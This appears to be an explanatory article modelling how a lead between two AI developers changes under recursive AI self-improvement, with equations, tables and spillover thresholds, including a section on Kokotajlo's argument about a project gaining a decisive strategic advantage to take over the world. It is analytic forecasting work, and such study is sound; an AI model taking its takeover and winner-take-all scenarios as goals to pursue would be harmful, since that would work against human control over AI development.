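# When a lead in AI development shrinks, holds or grows: two-developer models with partial spillovers

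## What do the models describe, and how is a lead measured?

Two-developer models of AI progress are small sets of equations about two AI developers, one ahead of the other. The developers can be companies or countries. Each improves its software with its own research and also picks up part of what the other discovers. Economists and AI forecasters use the models to work out whether the gap between the two closes, settles at some level or keeps growing. This matters for policy because how long a leader could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of the lead and how it changes in the meantime.

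"Lead" has several meanings, though, and they can disagree about the same pair of developers.

### One developer, one equation

In this literature, "software" means roughly everything in an AI system apart from the chips. The definition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, includes network architectures, training methods, data and the tools that developers build around a finished model. A developer's software level, $S$, is how much AI capability it gets from a unit of computing power ("compute"). One measure of $S$, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is based on the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so $S$ rose 700-fold by this measure.

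The basic equation says how fast $S$ rises:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = C^{\lambda} \times S^{p}$$

The left side is the speed of progress, or how much $S$ grows per unit of time. $C$ is research compute, the computing power that the developer uses for research. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes how much faster progress becomes when $C$ increases. With $\lambda = 0.6$, four times the compute gives about 2.3 times the speed, because teams working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. The last factor, $S^p$, describes how a developer's current level affects its further progress. Most of what follows depends on $p$, the feedback exponent.

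The equation goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones of how new ideas arise. The origin of $p$ is easier to see in the version that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses (Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI). That version describes the proportional growth rate of software. In the notation here, and with time units that make the productivity constant equal to 1, it reads:

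$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = C^{\lambda} \times S^{-\beta}$$

Beta ($\beta$) measures diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further percentage gain takes more work. With $\beta = 0.5$, every doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 29% if research input stays the same. Multiplying both sides by $S$ brings back the basic equation with $p = 1 - \beta$. This value of $p$ applies when people do the research and $C$ stands for the whole research input, including staff.

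If the developer's own AI does the research, the same chips do more research as the software improves, so the research input becomes $C \times S$. This adds $\lambda$ to the exponent in the growth equation, giving $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the switch from human to AI researchers raises $p$ from 0.5 to 1.1. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by 7%, instead of lowering it by 29%.

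Whether $p$ ends up above 1 depends on whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Economists express this as the returns to research, $r = \lambda / \beta$, which is roughly the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If $r$ is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

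Forethought shows both outcomes in a toy model that counts progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the growing workforce needs 3 months and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, later doublings come faster still, and efficiency becomes infinite in month 8. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before. By the same formula, $r \approx 0.63$ when the number of papers triples each time, and $r \approx 1.7$ when it rises by half.

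Real laboratories fall between the two values of $p$, since people and AI systems now share the work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress depends on people, AI and several possible bottlenecks. Their total elasticity plays the role of $p$, so growth slows when it is below 1, is steady at 1 and accelerates by itself above 1. By their rough calculation, the feedback is currently below 1 but strengthening. Even under full automation, $1 + \lambda - \beta$ may be too high because, as Epoch AI points out, the formula treats research as pure thinking. If progress also needs experiments, and better software doesn't make them much cheaper, the feedback is weaker than the formula implies.

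### Two developers and what passes between them

A two-developer model needs little more than the one-developer equation written once for each developer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) already has an equation for each AI firm, with the firm's own algorithm quality, research compute and staff. Here the leader has software level $S_L$ and the follower $S_F$, and $k$ is the leader's research compute divided by the follower's. Without spillovers the two equations are independent, and the next section solves them for that case.

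In practice, developers gain a good deal from each other's work. They publish papers, staff change jobs and take their knowledge with them, rivals study and copy released products, and secrets leak or get stolen. Economists call such gains spillovers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also counts shared software, shared infrastructure and access to the same models. In its model, spillovers affect more than the gap, because two developers whose own feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration can accelerate as a pair if enough of each one's gains reach the other.

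The two-developer models depend mainly on three quantities: the feedback exponent $p$, the spillover share $\sigma$ (sigma) and the diffusion lag $\tau$ (tau). The spillover share is the fraction of a rival's new innovations that a developer gains without discovering them itself. The diffusion lag is the time between one developer's innovation and the other's use of it. With a share of 0.3 and a lag of six months, the follower is using three of every ten of the leader's January innovations in July.

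### Three measures of a lead

The most obvious measure of a lead is the difference in levels, $S_L - S_F$. The ratio lead, $q$, is the leader's level divided by the follower's. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

The table shows two hypothetical developers. Both double their software at the same times, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

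| Month | Follower's level | Leader's level | Difference | Ratio lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 months |
| 18 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 months |
| 21 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 months |

All three columns measure the lead correctly, but over 21 months the difference grows eightfold, the ratio doesn't change, and the clock-time lead falls from a year to six weeks.

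The last two columns are related. When the follower grows at a steady rate, the clock-time lead is the number of doublings between the two developers multiplied by the follower's doubling time. For example, a leader 1.5 times ahead of a follower that doubles every six months has a clock-time lead of about 3.5 months. A clock-time lead can therefore shrink because the ratio falls, or because the follower starts to double faster, even if the ratio stays the same.

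A lead measured in time also depends on what the leader is assumed to do in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country and distinguishes the gap in capability, the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the catch-up time (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). In its illustrative numbers, the follower lags by six months but would need twelve to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes.

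Gan also shows that catch-up time can change while the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both countries pause and freeze their capabilities, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months. A year into the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. He fitted these figures to a published scenario, not to measurements of any country, so they do little more than illustrate the mechanism. His catch-up time also differs from the clock-time lead defined above, which assumes that the leader keeps working and the follower keeps learning from it.

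The meaning of a lead also depends on its scale. In Gan's model, research productivity rises exponentially with his capability index, so a difference of 0.1 on the index always means about 1.26 times the productivity. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) instead measures the lead as the difference in score between a developer and its best rival. It finds that a gap 10 points larger is associated with 4.8 points more improvement afterwards, and the relation is positive for 10 of 12 developers. This is evidence that developers catch up in points, mostly in the categories where they were weak. It doesn't show how many months the laggards gained, since a point near the top of the scale may take more research than one lower down.

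### Kokotajlo's mistake about ideas and time

Conclusions about a lead can depend heavily on how it is measured, as one well-documented case shows. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) argued against a view then common among people who expected gradual progress. They thought the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with innovation spread over many projects. No project would out-innovate the rest of the world combined, so none could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo accepted the premise, which Paul Christiano had summed up by saying that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

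His argument started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of about 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive at several points in the last three centuries. He reasoned that if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a project needs shrinks in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years, and that leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

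The remaining step was that a leading project could keep such a lead. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, since people and institutions would change far more slowly than AI research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. He also expected investors or governments to fund a secretive project for several years, as Google's parent company was then funding DeepMind. (Whether hoarding would work in practice is a separate question, for a later section.)

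A toy model supported this step. Projects discover innovations and choose whether to publish each one or keep it private. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the largest private hoard therefore has the most to work with, even though the other projects together innovate faster. Its hoard also grows a little faster than anyone else's, so the gap to the runner-up widens. Kokotajlo added that feedback from AI to research would widen it further. He imagined a one-year lead that leaks cut to six months midway, when six months would be worth 15 to 150 years at the old pace. (A speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes it 5 to 50.)

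Kokotajlo had promised an improved version within two weeks, but a later edit to the post explains that he never published it because he found a big mistake while writing it. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, public by January 2021, describes the mistake. The toy model showed a growing lead in ideas, which he had mistaken for a growing lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

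The review restates the toy model so that a project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use ($p = 1$ in the notation above). If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader's margin in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The basic equation gives the same result for any $p$ if the two developers have equal compute and learn nothing from each other, because the follower then retraces the leader's path a fixed time later.

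He then drops the assumption that everyone hoards their ideas. Suppose the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas in-house, and the other 90% are public. Most of the acceleration now comes from public ideas, which push both developers equally, like a strong wind behind two cars. The leader's margin in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

In an invented example, the leader has 1,000 ideas and the follower 910. Each year the leader gains 100 ideas, 90 of them public, and the follower gains only those 90. The follower is therefore one year behind, since it needs a year to reach the leader's current total. Both rates then rise tenfold. After a year at the new pace, the leader has 2,000 ideas and the follower 1,810. The margin has more than doubled, from 90 ideas to 190, and the ratio has hardly changed, at about 1.10. But the follower now gains 900 ideas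 a year, so it is only about two and a half months behind. The speedup accounts for all of the fall in the lead measured in time. If the pace then stayed constant, that lead would slowly start to grow again.

This undercut the part of the 2019 argument that needed a lead to last. According to the review, holding a 3-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as growing a 3-year lead into a 30-year one was in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo recommended leaving the post out of an annual review of the forum's best work, and told a commenter who disagreed that the corrected argument came close to the opposite conclusion. But he thought a single corporation would probably still gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

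A commenter then asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky" and said there was probably a better way that tied the advantage to the lead in ideas. In his original argument, the lead in years needed for a decisive advantage already shrank in proportion to the speed-up in progress. If a leader's actual lead in years shrinks by the same proportion, the speed-up by itself brings the leader no closer to a decisive advantage or further from it.

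The wind in Kokotajlo's example comes from the rest of the world. In a model with only two developers, anything either developer gains without its own work comes from the other. Kokotajlo has since described such a case. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a 2026 interview in which he says that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

### The ratio first, with clock time alongside

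The following sections track the ratio lead and give the clock-time lead next to it. They don't use the difference, because its size depends on the units. Counting software in multiples of GPT-2's efficiency instead of GPT-3's, for example, changes every difference but doesn't change the ratios. The ratio also suits the equation, since it rises exactly when the leader's proportional growth rate is higher than the follower's. When AI does the research, the ratio also measures how much more research the leader gets from the same chips.

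Clock time is still needed because the ratio doesn't show how many months a leader has for pausing, testing a system or responding to a rival. In the table above, the leader is pulling away when the lead is measured as a difference but not when it is measured as a ratio, and a government counting on a year's margin would have six weeks.

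## When does a lead grow if rivals learn nothing from each other?

Without spillovers, each developer follows the basic equation by itself:

$$\frac{dS_L}{dt} = C_L^{\lambda} \times S_L^{\,p}, \qquad \frac{dS_F}{dt} = C_F^{\lambda} \times S_F^{\,p}$$

Dividing each side by the developer's own software level gives its proportional growth rate, $g = C^{\lambda} \times S^{p-1}$. Whether the ratio lead widens depends on one rate divided by the other:

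$$\frac{g_L}{g_F} = k^{\lambda} \times q^{\,p-1}$$

The first factor is the leader's advantage in compute, and the second is the effect of its existing software lead. The ratio lead grows if their product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The two-developer results below follow algebraically from this expression, except where a source is named.

The sign of $p - 1$ decides whether being ahead helps or hurts. With people doing the research it is $-\beta$, which is negative, and with AI doing it $\lambda - \beta$, which is positive only if $r$ is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) both use the same exponent for automated research, though the latter warns that the model is highly simplistic. (Ord writes $r$ for the exponent that is $p$ here, so his threshold of $r = 1$ is $p = 1$ in this notation.)

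### Equal compute

If both developers have the same compute, $k^{\lambda} = 1$ and only the software factor remains. The leader then grows more slowly than its rival when $p < 1$, at the same rate when $p = 1$, and faster when $p > 1$.

Forethought supposes that software doubles in one month when AI takes over the research. With $r = 0.7$, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If a second lab with the same chips reaches every level one month later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 when it finishes its first doubling, but only 1.2 when it finishes its fifth, after about ten months.

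Forethought also has a version in which each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, which corresponds to $r = 3$. The leader then finishes its fifth doubling after 74 days and is about 10 times ahead. In both versions the second lab stays one month behind.

With equal compute, the ratio lead is the factor by which the follower will grow before it reaches the leader's current level. A one-month head start gives a lead of one month's progress at the current pace, so the lead grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when progress slows down.

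### More compute, with people doing the research

Suppose now that the leader also has more compute, and that people do the research. The leader's growth rate divided by the follower's is $k^{\lambda} \times q^{-\beta}$. At first the compute factor dominates and the lead grows. But the larger $q$ gets, the harder the leader's next improvement is compared with the follower's, and at some point the two factors cancel. That happens when $q^{\beta} = k^{\lambda}$, or

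$$q = k^{\lambda/\beta} = k^{r}$$

The solved equation, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses for a single developer, gives the same result. With constant research input, it is $S^{\beta} = S_0^{\beta} + \beta C^{\lambda} t$, where $S_0$ is the starting level. The $S_0^{\beta}$ term stays fixed while the other term keeps growing, so the head start eventually stops mattering and the lead depends only on the difference in research input.

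With $r = 0.8$, a developer with twice its rival's input ends up at about 1.7 times its rival's level, even if it starts behind. Because $C$ includes staff here, a developer with twice the chips but the same number of researchers would end up with a smaller lead.

### More compute, with AI doing the research

If AI does the research and $r$ is below 1, the two factors still cancel eventually, but much later. The condition is now $k^{\lambda} \times q^{\lambda - \beta} = 1$, which gives

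$$q = k^{\lambda/(\beta - \lambda)} = k^{r/(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.8$ the exponent is 4, so twice the compute gives a 16-fold software lead. The lead ends up about nine times as large as it would with human researchers, even though each developer's growth rate falls over time.

The number is this large because better software speeds up further software research. A compute lead of 2 supports a software lead of $2^{0.8}$, or 1.7. When AIs do the research, better software gets more research out of each chip, so the leader's research input becomes $2 \times 1.74 \approx 3.5$ times the follower's. That supports a software lead of 2.7, which raises the input lead to 5.4 and the software lead to 3.9. Each round adds less to the exponent on the compute lead than the last, because $r$ is below 1, and the exponent approaches $r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = r/(1-r)$.

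The final lead is very sensitive to $r$. The table shows where a developer with twice the compute ends up.

| Returns to research ($r$) | People do the research | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times ahead | 2 times ahead |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 512 |

In the right-hand column, an error of 0.1 in $r$ can change the answer by a factor of 32. Current estimates of $r$ are much less precise than that.

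These are also end points, and a race may be over long before it reaches them. Suppose $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, and two developers start with equal software, but one has twice the compute. The developer with less compute initially doubles its software level every three months. If people do the research, the other developer's software is 1.5 times as good after a year, most of the way to the end point of 1.7. If AI does the research, the lead is 3.2 times after one year, 8.8 after five and 11 after ten. By year five the follower's own software is about 760 times better than at the start, and it is unclear whether software can improve that much on a fixed stock of chips.

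The result also assumes that AI does all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, although their share shrinks as AI improves. Progress then depends on whichever is slower, the growth in research output per chip or the shrinking of the human share. If the human share is the tighter limit, research output approaches a ceiling set by the number of researchers, however many chips a developer has. Applied to two developers, this means the compute factor does not affect the long-run ratio. If they had equal staff and returns on the human side were below 1, the leader's extra chips would give it only a temporary lead, and the ratio would drift back towards 1.

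### Returns of exactly 1

When $r = 1$ and AI does the research, $p = 1$, so a developer's software level no longer affects its growth rate. Each developer's software grows exponentially at a rate of $C^{\lambda}$. The ratio lead stays constant if the developers have equal compute and grows exponentially if they don't.

For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.6$ and the follower doubles every six months. A leader with twice the compute grows 1.5 times as fast and doubles every four months. If the two start level, the leader is 2.0 times ahead after one year, 4.2 times after two and 8.5 times after three.

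Forethought describes how people might keep progress close to a value of exactly 1, which would otherwise look like a coincidence. They put up barriers if AI seems to be moving too fast and take them down if it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during COVID. Two developers that each kept growing steadily would still move apart if one had more chips, unless the barriers slowed that one more.

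### Returns above 1

If $r$ is above 1 and AI does all the research, being ahead makes a developer grow faster. With equal compute, the ratio lead grows from any starting value above 1 and doesn't settle.

The basic equation then reaches infinity on a definite date, which is $1/((p-1)g)$ away for a developer whose growth rate is now $g$. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with $p = 1.39$ and a growth rate that starts at one doubling per 4.5 months, in which the curve reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The table adds a second developer with the same compute, three months behind, whose curve reaches infinity after 19.65 months.

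| Month | Leader's software (start = 1) | Ratio lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 12 | 26 | 3.6 | 3 months |
| 15 | 375 | 14 | 3 months |
| 16 | 4,100 | 83 | 3 months |

This is the arithmetic behind several recent warnings. Ord writes that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies with small differences in technical skill. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. None of them solves a two-developer model, but the equation supports their warnings if the lead that counts is the ratio. It does not support the idea that the leader gains time, since with equal compute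 the leader is three months ahead at both the start and the end.

The infinity is not essential. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it to happen, and he gives a reason why it may not. In each round of improvement, the AI designs a successor, someone trains it, and the successor starts work. If a round can't get shorter than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and their finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed deployment delay. The delay could be substantial, since Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more.

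Growth can still accelerate under these conditions, and then the ratio lead keeps growing. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of the current level, so starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A rival one generation behind trails by a factor of 2, then 3, then 7, then 43. If software has a ceiling, however, the follower reaches it later than the leader by the length of the clock-time lead, and the ratio returns to 1.

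Li and colleagues mainly study improvements that arrive at random times, which makes the blow-up date random too. Their formulas imply that, in the example above, the date has a standard deviation of about 2.3 months if each improvement raises software by 10%, and about seven months if each one doubles it. With a standard deviation of seven months, a follower three months behind would often reach blow-up first. The spread shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, so a three-month lead is much safer when the leader is close to blow-up.

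### How much compute offsets a software deficit?

If returns are 1 or less, a developer with more compute always overtakes its rival eventually, however far behind it starts. If returns are above 1, it may not, because better software also speeds up growth. The outcome then depends on whether the compute advantage or the software advantage is larger.

Take $p = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ (so $\beta = 0.5$ and $r = 2$), and let one developer have twice the compute. Write $x$ for its software level divided by its rival's. It grows faster than the rival if

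$$2 \times x^{0.5} > 1$$

or $x > 1/4$. A developer with twice the chips therefore pulls ahead if its software is more than a quarter as good as the rival's.

Suppose the rival's level would go to infinity in month 12. If the developer with more compute starts at exactly a quarter of the rival's level, the ratio between them never changes and both levels go to infinity in month 12. If it starts at 0.36 of the rival's level, it overtakes the rival in month 8 and its level goes to infinity in month 10. If it starts at 0.2, the rival's level goes to infinity first, and the ratio of the rival's level to its own grows from 5 to infinity.

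In the last of these cases, the rival's lead shrinks in clock time, from 7.4 months at the start to 1.4 months at month 12, even though its ratio lead is infinite by then. With a few more months, the developer with more chips would have won. Which of the two measures matters more depends on what the rival can do with an enormous lead in 1.4 months.

A developer with $k$ times the compute pulls ahead if its relative software level is above $k^{-r/(r-1)}$. When $r$ is below 1, the lead settles at this value, but when $r$ is above 1, any small deviation from it grows. The closer $r$ is to 1, the larger the software deficit that extra compute can make up. With twice the compute and $r = 1.2$, software 1/64 as good as the rival's is enough. With Li and colleagues' illustrative values ($\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$), the threshold for a developer with twice the compute is about 1/12. Their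 $\lambda$ is unusually high (Ord and Tadepalli both assume that it can't exceed 1), but for a given $k$ the threshold depends only on $r$. A smaller advantage in compute makes up for much less. With 20% more chips and $r = 2$, a developer needs software about 70% as good as its rival's.

### What happens to the clock-time lead?

The ratio lead behaves differently in each regime, but as long as both developers' compute stays constant the clock-time lead follows one formula. At any given software level, a developer with $k$ times the compute progresses $k^{\lambda}$ times as fast. The leader therefore passes through the same levels as the follower, only faster. If the follower is $h$ months behind at the start, then after $t$ months it is

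$$h + (k^{\lambda} - 1) \times t$$

months behind. The feedback exponent $p$ doesn't appear in it. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.8$ and twice the compute, the leader is 8.9 months ahead after a year whether people or AI do the research, although its software is 1.5 times as good in one case and 3.2 times in the other.

If the leader has less compute than the follower, $k^{\lambda}$ is below 1 and the lead runs out after $h/(1 - k^{\lambda})$ months. Gan similarly concludes that if a leading country slows below the pace of the follower's own research, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes first.

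In practice, compute grows. Suppose both developers double their chips every six months and the leader always has twice as many as the follower. The follower then has as many chips as the leader had six months earlier. If $r$ is below 1, the clock-time lead settles at six months instead of growing forever, and the ratio lead settles at the same values as before.

In Gan's model of the leader, compute also doubles every six months, and the feedback exponent is 2 if software is measured by research productivity. If a follower repeated the leader's path six months later, including its chips, and there was no diffusion, the leader would start 1.14 times ahead. When the leader finished 18 months later, it would be 5.1 times ahead, but its lead in time would still be six months.

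The table covers the case where compute is constant and the leader starts ahead in software. In the columns for unequal compute, the leader has $k > 1$ times the follower's compute.

| Regime | Ratio lead, equal compute | Ratio lead, unequal compute | Clock-time lead, equal compute | Clock-time lead, unequal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research, $\beta > 0$ | Falls towards 1 | Settles at $k^{r}$ | Constant | Grows by $k^{\lambda} - 1$ months per month |
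| AI does the research, $r < 1$ | Falls towards 1 | Settles at $k^{r/(1-r)}$ | Constant | Grows by $k^{\lambda} - 1$ months per month |
| AI does the research, $r = 1$ | Constant | Grows exponentially | Constant | Grows by $k^{\lambda} - 1$ months per month |
| AI does the research, $r > 1$ | Grows without limit | Grows without limit, sooner | Constant until the leader's blow-up | Grows by $k^{\lambda} - 1$ months per month until the leader's blow-up |

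## How large a spillover share stops a lead from growing?

The last section ended with a lead that grows without limit. This happens when AI does the research, returns are above 1, the two developers have equal compute and neither learns anything from the other. Now suppose that each developer gains its own innovations plus a share $\sigma$ of the other's, with no delay:

$$\frac{dS_L}{dt} = I_L + \sigma I_F, \qquad \frac{dS_F}{dt} = I_F + \sigma I_L$$

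Here $I_L = C_L^{\lambda} S_L^{\,p}$, the right-hand side of the basic equation, is what the leader discovers by itself, and $I_F$ is the same for the follower. Suppose the leader's own research adds 100 units of software in a month, the follower's adds 60, and the spillover share is 25%. The leader gains 115 units and the follower gains 85. The leader discovered 1.67 times as much as the follower but gained only 1.35 times as much.

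*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) uses this form to model two competing firms whose research lowers their production costs. Each firm's unit cost falls by the amount of its own research plus a fraction of its rival's. The paper calls that fraction $\beta$, but it is the spillover share $\sigma$ and is unrelated to the $\beta$ used here for diminishing returns. The model covers a single round of research and sales, so it has no lead that could grow or shrink over time. Putting the same sum into the growth equation lets us study how a lead changes. Except where a source is named, the results below are new algebra and arithmetic from the two equations above, not published findings.

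### From the two equations to the ratio

Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

$$\frac{dS_L}{dS_F} = \frac{m + \sigma}{1 + \sigma m}, \qquad m = \frac{I_L}{I_F} = k^{\lambda} q^{\,p}$$

The left side is how many units of software the leader gains for each unit the follower gains, and $m$ is the leader's own discoveries divided by the follower's. The ratio lead $q$ grows if the left side is larger than $q$ and shrinks if it is smaller. If the leader has twice the follower's software, for example, its ratio lead grows only if it gains more than two units for each unit the follower gains.

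If $p = 1.5$, compute is equal and the leader is twice as far along as the follower, the leader's own research produces $2^{1.5} = 2.83$ times as much as the follower's. Without spillovers, the leader gains 2.83 units for each unit the follower gains, so the 2:1 ratio between them rises. With a spillover share of 10%, it gains 2.28 units for each of the follower's, and the ratio still rises, but more slowly. With a share of 40%, it gains only 1.51, and the ratio falls.

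Compute appears in this expression only through $k$. If both developers double their chips at the same time, both move faster, but the ratio takes the same values at the same software levels.

### The critical share

With equal compute, the point at which a small lead stops growing has a simple formula. Subtracting the follower's equation from the leader's gives the growth of the difference between them:

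$$\frac{d(S_L - S_F)}{dt} = (1 - \sigma)(I_L - I_F)$$

Only the unshared part of the research widens the difference. If the leader is 1% ahead, its own research output is about $p$% higher, so the difference grows at a rate proportional to $p(1 - \sigma)$. Both software levels, meanwhile, grow at a rate proportional to $1 + \sigma$, since each developer gets all of its own research and a share of the other's. The ratio lead grows only if the difference grows faster than the levels, or $p(1 - \sigma) > 1 + \sigma$. Solving for $\sigma$ gives the critical share:

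$$\sigma^{*} = \frac{p - 1}{p + 1}$$

A small lead grows if the spillover share is below this value, but a large lead may not. Above this value, every lead shrinks.

If AI does all the research, $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, and the critical share depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the returns $r$.

| Returns to research ($r$) | Critical share, $\lambda = 1$ | Critical share, $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
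| 1.2 | 8% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 25% | 17% |
| No diminishing returns ($\beta = 0$) | 33% | 23% |

The critical share can't exceed one third unless $\lambda$ is above 1 or $\beta$ is negative, and a negative $\beta$ would mean that improvements become easier to find as software gets better. Li and colleagues' illustrative values give a critical share of 16%. Even with $\lambda = 1$, a spillover share of 30% would stop a lead from growing unless returns were above 7. So a software intelligence explosion doesn't automatically produce a growing ratio lead. Returns have to be above 1 for progress to accelerate, but well above 1 for the ratio lead to grow despite even moderate spillovers.

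When $p$ is 1, the critical share is zero, as in Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where a project's speed is proportional to the ideas it can use. With equal compute, a ratio lead then stays constant if both developers keep everything secret, and any leak makes it shrink.

Below $p = 1$ the lead shrinks even without spillovers, and $p$ may be below 1 today. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this gain would have to be about 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. The critical share could become relevant if automation goes further.

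### Below the critical share, the ratio has a ceiling

If the spillover share $\sigma$ is above zero, the ratio between leader and follower can't grow without limit. The follower receives at least a fraction $\sigma$ of everything the leader discovers, so the leader gains at most $1/\sigma$ units for each unit the follower gains. With a share of 10%, the ratio can't settle above 10, however strong the feedback.

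The actual resting point is lower, because the follower also does research of its own. It is the value of $q$ at which the leader gains exactly $q$ units for each of the follower's. With equal compute that means

$$\sigma = \frac{q^{\,p} - q}{q^{\,p+1} - 1}$$

For $p$ above 1, the right-hand side falls steadily from the critical share at $q = 1$ towards zero as $q$ rises, so every share below the critical one has exactly one resting ratio above 1. With $p = 1.5$, where the critical share is 20%, the ratio settles at 14.8 for a share of 5%, at 6.0 for 10% and at 3.0 for 15%. At shares of 20% or more, it returns to 1. A lead shrinks if it starts above the resting ratio and grows if it starts below it, so with a share of 10%, a tenfold lead shrinks to 6 and a 1.5-fold lead grows to 6.

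The difference $S_L - S_F$ never levels off. By the equation for the difference above, it grows whenever the leader discovers more than the follower and the spillover share is below 100%. At a share of 40%, the difference keeps growing even as the ratio falls towards 1.

Without any spillovers, there is no ceiling on the lead. Trade theorists have long studied this special case. *Technology and Trade* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) surveys models in which producers learn from experience, including one by Paul Krugman in which two countries learn only from their own factories. Each country gets better at the goods it already makes and learns nothing about the others, so the initial pattern of trade locks in. Krugman's countries differ from AI developers in that they specialise in different goods and learn by producing, not through research, but his result also depends on no knowledge crossing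 the border.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models trailing the frontier would still catch up in the long run as long as the progress that the whole field shares doesn't fall to zero. Leading companies may keep some gains to themselves through secrecy, proprietary data, or innovations that only fit one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding tools, which would slow the trailing models down. The two-developer equations give a weaker result when $p$ is above 1. A small positive share limits the ratio, but the limit can be high. At a share of 1% and $p = 1.5$, the leader ends up 89 times ahead.

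### When the leader also has more compute

Now suppose the leader has enough extra compute to do research twice as fast as the follower would at the same software level ($k^{\lambda} = 2$). With $p = 0.5$, which can describe human research or AI research with returns below 1, the ratio settles at 4 without spillovers. At that point the leader discovers $2 \times 4^{0.5} = 4$ times as much as the follower, which keeps the ratio at 4.

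At a share of 25%, the lead shrinks. For every unit the follower discovers, the leader gains $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$ units and the follower $1 + 1 = 2$. The leader gains only 2.1 times as much, which is too little to maintain its lead. As the lead shrinks, so does the leader's research advantage, and the ratio settles at about 1.7. At that point the leader discovers 2.64 units for each of the follower's, and the two gain 2.89 and 1.66 units respectively. At a share of 50%, the ratio settles at 1.3.

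The table compares this case with one where feedback is stronger, at $p = 1.5$. Each entry is the leader's eventual ratio lead.

| Spillover share | $p = 1.5$, equal compute | $p = 1.5$, $k^{\lambda} = 2$ | $p = 0.5$, $k^{\lambda} = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | No limit | 4.0 |
| 5% | 14.8 | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
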